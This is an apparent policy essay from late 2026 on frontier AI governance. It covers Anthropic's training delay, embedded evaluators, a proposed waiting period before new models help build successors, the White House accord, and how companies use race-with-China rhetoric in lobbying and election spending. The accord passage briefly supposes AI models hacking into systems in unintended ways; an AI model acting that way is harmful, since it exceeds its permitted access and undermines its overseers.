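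Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, it was delaying a model alone. The two decisions are compatible, but the old promise was meant to bind the company when it had the most to lose by stopping, whereas Anthropic chose when to start the new delay and decides when it has made enough progress to end it. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the new measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

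The delay is also a small test of the claim that a company cannot afford to slow down by itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company. But one morning's share price is weak evidence about a six-month delay, and we will not know whether customers leave until well into 2027.

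Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. They proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and limits on how intelligent superintelligence should be allowed to become. These limits would change over time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly an employee's access. In Amodei's plan, the evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic has brought in people from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

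Any agreement on pacing would need some arrangement in which evaluators could tell each company's rivals whether it was keeping its word without revealing how its models work.

The comparison with banking has a serious flaw. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose heavy penalties on a bank that ignores them, as the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power, and the company can presumably end the arrangement. An unfavourable report would still embarrass the company, and might move customers or legislators to act. Voluntary evaluators are therefore useful, but only if they are free to publish without the company's approval.

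### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Amodei's November essay also outlines a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five main elements. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, not only before release. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block their training or release. Every company would have embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. And a company whose models reached certain levels of ability could not go further until its safety and security had improved to match.

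The waiting period, the newest idea, would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which its staff may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable.

Suppose a company finishes a much better model every six months and would otherwise immediately use it to help build the next one. If it waited 60 to 90 days first, its research on new abilities would have to rely on the previous model for a third to a half of the time. With a 14-day wait, that share would be about 8 per cent. Either wait would slow progress without stopping it. During the wait, safety researchers would have a better model than the people working on new abilities.

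The gap between 14 days and 90 fits a company that would slow down a lot if its competitors had to do the same, but only a little otherwise. It also fits a company that likes to look responsible without giving up much. Whether Anthropic works for a law that would burden it more, and whether it accepts the law's details, could show which explanation is right.

Amodei also considered limiting the compute that companies use for research. He prefers to block training until safeguards are ready, because this rewards a company for making its models safer, according to Johnson. But somebody has to decide when the safeguards are good enough, and he suggests giving this task to the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A cap on compute would reward safety work less, but inspectors could check it by measuring compute, without having to judge a model's character.

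He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also wants it to leave companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Liability alone would not be enough for the worst risks, since a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

### Trump's reply and the objection about China

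President Trump answered the September essay by writing on social media that "whoever wins AI, wins". The journalist Elliot Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Leavy says a country could win by supplying the free, open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and argues that Amodei's plan threatens both routes. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Open models could not meet a requirement that somebody be able to withdraw a faulty model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

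Open weights do conflict with the power to withdraw a model. But American companies fell behind in open models before any of them slowed down, mainly because the leading ones prefer to sell access to closed models. The rules Amodei proposes would apply only to models at or near the frontier, so American companies could still give away less powerful ones. Leavy's other point, about superintelligence, depends on how much of its lead the United States would lose, and a delay of some weeks would reduce that lead only slightly.

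Amodei accepts that there is a race and that it matters who wins. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he opposes stopping development altogether. He proposes to protect the American lead mainly through stricter controls on chip exports, and to give up some of that lead for safety. His disagreement with the president is therefore mostly about premise 4, whether weaker safety is a good way to win.

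On 29 September, Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it too, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of this. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.

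Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu. The accord sets no penalty for breaking it and no limit on the speed of development. But the administration asked all the leading American companies to adopt several safety measures at once, which shows that it no longer treats every such measure as helping China.

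### What was in force in early December 2026

| Measure | Status | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| State laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency about frontier models | Passed | Yes |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed on 29 September | No |
| Hotline with China for reporting AI incidents | The White House has taken steps to set it up | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | At work | No |
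| OpenAI's delay in training its most powerful models | Carried out in September | No |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model | In progress until at least January | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for capability research | Adopted as an experiment | No |
| Federal law overriding state AI laws | Proposed | Not enacted |
| Amodei's federal testing rules and 60-to-90-day wait | Proposed | Not enacted |

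The state laws are the only binding rules in the table, and the administration has tried to override them. They require companies to disclose risks but do not make them wait. The Democrats won the House of Representatives in November, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI and data centres. Their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority for a Democratic majority. Any bill would still have to pass the Senate and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

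## Who gains from talk of a race

Companies that describe AI as a race with China have used the description to ask for public money, government contracts, faster permits and lighter rules. That is a good reason to check their claims about China, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. People who warn about the dangers of AI can also profit when others believe them.

### What the critics claim

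In 2017 Sam Altman sought billions of dollars for OpenAI from the American government, warning intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing the New Yorker. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a similar American project.

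Early academic work on race rhetoric was more concerned with safety than with money. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

By 2025 critics were paying more attention to who profits. The AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, argued that talk of an arms race wins American companies support from their own government and perhaps from others, lets them present any call for accountability as an attack on the national interest, and makes them look too strategically important to fail. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a paper from August 2025, argues that policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create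 "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation". In a review of writing on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks found critics who said the story exaggerates China's abilities and promotes the interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

Companies were using the race argument well before there were frontier models to regulate. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. According to AI Now, the industry also cited the race when it opposed a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers test powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". Because companies use the same argument against privacy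 law, antitrust law and safety tests, it is weak evidence of how much harm any one of those laws would do.

Defence companies used the race to argue for government spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir, which makes the same argument, has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The companies benefited from a policy they had argued for, but the Pentagon might have bought their products anyway.

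Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund, launched alongside his essays on the race, now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. It invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, all of which would gain if governments took his advice. Transformer also has an interest, which it discloses, because its main funder has paid for research at organisations that shaped President Biden's controls on chips for China.

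### What OpenAI asked for

Company filings are better evidence than speeches because they link the race to particular requests. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI (2025) sent the White House fifteen pages of proposals for the AI Action Plan. The company warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and cited Chinese competition to support each main group of requests.

| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China | Effect on safety |
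|---|---|---|
| A voluntary federal scheme that would shield its members from state laws on frontier-model security | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | Would weaken legal duties |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the works anyway | None |
| Tax credits, loans, purchase guarantees and faster permits for data centres and power lines | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that Beijing backs | None on AI, though environmental reviews would shrink |
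| Faster approval of AI tools for government use | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and armed forces | Might weaken checks on data security |
| Easier exports to friendly countries and continued controls on China | The world should build on American systems | Little |

Of OpenAI's requests, only relief from state laws would clearly weaken safety in the sense that matters here. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year and said they could bog down innovation. It named SB 1047, which California's governor had already vetoed, as the kind of law companies needed protection from. In exchange for relief, companies would work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis".

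OpenAI didn't estimate how much delay the state laws would cause. It did give figures for federal security approval, which it said took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months for the commercial equivalent. A delay of a year or more could matter when the American lead is only six to nine months. Without a similar figure for the state laws, a reader can't tell whether they threaten the lead or only inconvenience the companies.

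In its filing on copyright, OpenAI presented a dispute about payment as one about whether democracy survives. It wrote that if Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, calls the legal position defensible but objects to the rhetoric. He would prefer mandatory licences like those for music on the radio, under which American developers could still use the works but would have to pay their creators.

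Other AI companies took similar positions to OpenAI's. Google told the same consultation that copyright and privacy laws can "impede appropriate access to data", as Silicon Republic's *US AI Action Plan* reports. Anthropic supported the administration's aim to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". It also belongs to AI Progress (2025), along with OpenAI, Google and Meta. The coalition linked existing copyright law to American competitiveness.

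The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, says much of the resulting plan echoes industry lobbyists' talking points. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't prove the lobbying changed anyone's mind. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order in January, two months before OpenAI sent its proposals, so the government already wanted lighter rules when the company asked for them.

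### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent $50.9 million on direct lobbying, according to a count by the campaign group Issue One cited in Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms*. Companies of this size lobby on taxes, trade and much else, so the total doesn't show how much they spent opposing safety rules.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the donors stated their aims. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported that at its launch in August 2025, the network promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140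 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors.

Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in that network, on condition that the money did not go to elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Anthropic's gift could still help campaigns, because paying for a group's other work can free money for them.

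The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier AI and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political spending, told the New York Times that such spending is mainly meant to warn other politicians about the risk of opposing the companies.

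The side that wanted rules spent more overall. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million from super PACs that favoured the industry and $44.4 million from those that favoured safety or opposed the industry's power. Some of the second sum came from teachers' unions and Democratic donors, so the comparison isn't simply between Anthropic's money and OpenAI's. But anyone who treats political spending as proof of bad faith would have to suspect both sides.

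Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. White (2026) warns in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* against trusting the win rates such groups publish, because the groups spread small sums among candidates who were going to win anyway. In 2026, for example, the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

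The super PACs' advertisements were mostly about public safety and the cost of living rather than AI, according to Gadget Review. If the people paying for them had thought fear of China would win votes, they would presumably have used it. The race argument seems to have been more useful for persuading officials and donors.

### Selling chips to China to beat China

American chip makers have used the race to argue for selling more to China. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Amodei told an Axios event in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". At the same event, Lisa Su, head of the chip maker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay restricted but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology (Axios, *Race with China divides AI leaders,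 policymakers*, 2025).

Each company's position on export controls suits its business. Nvidia and AMD sell chips, and the controls close a huge market to them. Anthropic buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, who would have less compute under strict controls. AI Now calls the race a "double-edged sword" for the industry, since the same fear that helps AI developers win support has also made chip makers lose customers.

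The companies also disagree about what winning means. Every advanced chip sold to China helps the other side if winning means building superintelligence first, but those sales are part of winning if the goal is to get the world to use American products. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better than China developing its own.

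Under that definition, the race cannot support premise 2, because a contest for market share has no point after which the loser can never recover. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Someone who believes that has no reason to skip a test to build AGI a few weeks sooner. He could still argue that testing reduces sales, but a government department or bank buying AI might well prefer a tested product.

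The administration's behaviour fits a commercial contest better than a race to superintelligence. It planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China for 15 per cent of the revenue, and it allowed exports of Nvidia's powerful H200 under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were racing. Rhodium estimates that deals with China would leave the United States with a much smaller advantage in compute by 2030 than strict controls would. A government that accepts such a loss for revenue has a weak case for refusing a few weeks of testing because of China.

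### The same charge against people who warn

Critics also accuse people who warn about AI of acting in their own interest. A Nature editorial, quoted by the AI Now Institute, argued that talk of all-powerful machines makes countries compete to control them, attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists decide whose opinions count. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) also objects to the influence that AI companies and safety groups have over how much risk the armed forces should accept. It argues that a supposed arms race and speculation about extinction have both lowered older safety standards.

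When Amodei outlined a federal law on frontier AI in November 2026, Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The usual worry about capture is that large companies welcome rules that they can afford and their smaller competitors cannot. Amodei's rules would apply only near the frontier, which spares most start-ups. But Sacks's suspicion has some basis, because a challenger reaching the frontier would face new costs that Anthropic could pay out of much larger revenue.

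The details of the plan weaken the charge of regulatory capture. A compulsory wait before a new model can help build the next one would most set back the company with the best model, which is often Anthropic. The plan would also keep companies liable for harm. OpenAI's 2025 request that companies receive protection from liability in return for voluntary cooperation looks more like capture. Sacks has interests too, since Transformer lists him as an investor in Meta and xAI, which compete with Anthropic.

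Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. He writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that the proposals in Amodei's September essay "all benefit Anthropic", because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out.

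Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators, the most useful part of his essay, is about who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an outsider doing similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic or its investors paid the evaluators properly, the evaluators would depend on the company they were judging. Karpf compares this to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen. A levy on all frontier companies, with a public body choosing the evaluators and setting their pay, would deal with much of this problem.

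His claim that every proposal benefits Anthropic looks weaker after the company delayed training in November, though he could reply that Anthropic can end the delay whenever it likes.

Some of Anthropic's critics think it is too reckless rather than too cautious. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral promises to pause, which the company had defended by pointing to less careful competitors. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

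The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They could agree that Anthropic's words and actions conflict without agreeing on which should change. The number of signatures shows that many people distrust the company, but it doesn't measure how good its safeguards are.

### What the Cold War experts gained

According to Matias, the Cold War scientists in Benjamin Wilson's book *Strange Stability* advised the government, argued in public for arms control and worked in private for weapons makers. They could do all three because what Wilson calls "development without deployment" let them support research on a weapon while opposing its use, and the research money kept coming.

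One of Wilson's examples is Hans Bethe, whose calculations had helped rule out the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 1968 Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin published an article in Scientific American against a missile defence system. According to Wilson, their draft had supported the system, and the magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. The article made them models of the independent, outspoken scientist, although both had contracts with weapons makers at the time.

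Matias thinks well-funded people who describe future AI catastrophes may be trying to create something like the military-industrial complex, with secure jobs for themselves. He admits that independent researchers like him are also making a financial argument when they call for independent evaluation, since somebody would have to pay for it. He advises watching words such as "safety" and "alignment", which companies can define to suit themselves, as experts once did with "stability".

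Whatever contracts Bethe held, other physicists could examine for themselves the questions that decided whether missile defence would work, such as whether an attacker could fool it with cheap decoys. His interests would have mattered much more if readers had been relying on secret evidence that only he had seen. Claims about unreleased AI models and about Chinese intentions often rest on evidence of that kind.

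### What an interest proves

An interest makes a person's word weaker evidence without making the claim less likely to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is racing to build superintelligence. A company that profits from saying so would say it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false. After hearing the company, the listener should raise the estimate only to

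(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.43,

or 43 per cent. If the speaker stood to lose money by saying it, and would do so 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent if it were false, the estimate should rise to 80 per cent. In neither case should it fall. Critics who conclude from the companies' motives that there is no race are making a mistake, and the evidence from China that the government is not sprinting towards superintelligence is a much better argument for their view.

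Some self-interested claims are easy to check. Wang's statement that China was outspending the United States three to one looks doubtful, given that American companies have been putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres. He might have been counting only military or government spending, but if so, legislators needed to know that before voting on a budget.

Where checking is harder, it helps to ask whether the speaker has requested anything that would cost it money. In its 2025 filing, OpenAI asked for almost nothing that would have cost it much, though it has since delayed training and proposed shared limits. The chip controls that Anthropic supports cost it little and hurt its competitors, whereas binding tests and a delay in training could cost it a great deal. Even that cost may be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay, and looking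 careful may be good business. Supporting a law that the company can't later cancel is a better sign of sincerity than a voluntary sacrifice.

Developers would want free training data, cheap electricity and fewer state laws even if no Chinese company existed, so these requests are weak evidence that they believe in the race. A company that believed in it should be willing to spend heavily to stop China stealing its models. OpenAI's filing mentioned security for model weights as a possible requirement for data centres in friendly countries. But OpenAI was lukewarm about controls on the weights themselves, writing that such controls, "if any", should be balanced against the goal of getting American models into wider use.

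### Whether the public would trade safety for speed

Officials who cite the race often speak for the national interest, so public opinion matters. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. They asked them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

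Schmidt helped to pay for the survey, which makes its result more convincing than if it had come from a group campaigning for a pause. He chaired the commission that warned in 2021 that China's progress in AI "should concern all Americans", and his think tank exists to help the United States compete.

But the question combined AI safety with data security, which people may care about because of stolen passwords rather than loss of control. It also described the downside of rules as slower development, not a Chinese victory, so someone who accepts the race argument could fairly say that it left out the main reason for hurrying. A better survey would give people an estimate, such as a two-month delay that shortens a six-month lead to four months, and ask whether they would accept that delay in exchange for a particular set of tests.

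Newer evidence shows that voters care about AI, but it shows less clearly what they would trade for it. Gage reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 elections, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. On the same day, voters voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills, water or jobs, and a person can oppose a data centre nearby while wanting America to have the best AI. But the companies can't easily claim that the public has asked them to hurry.
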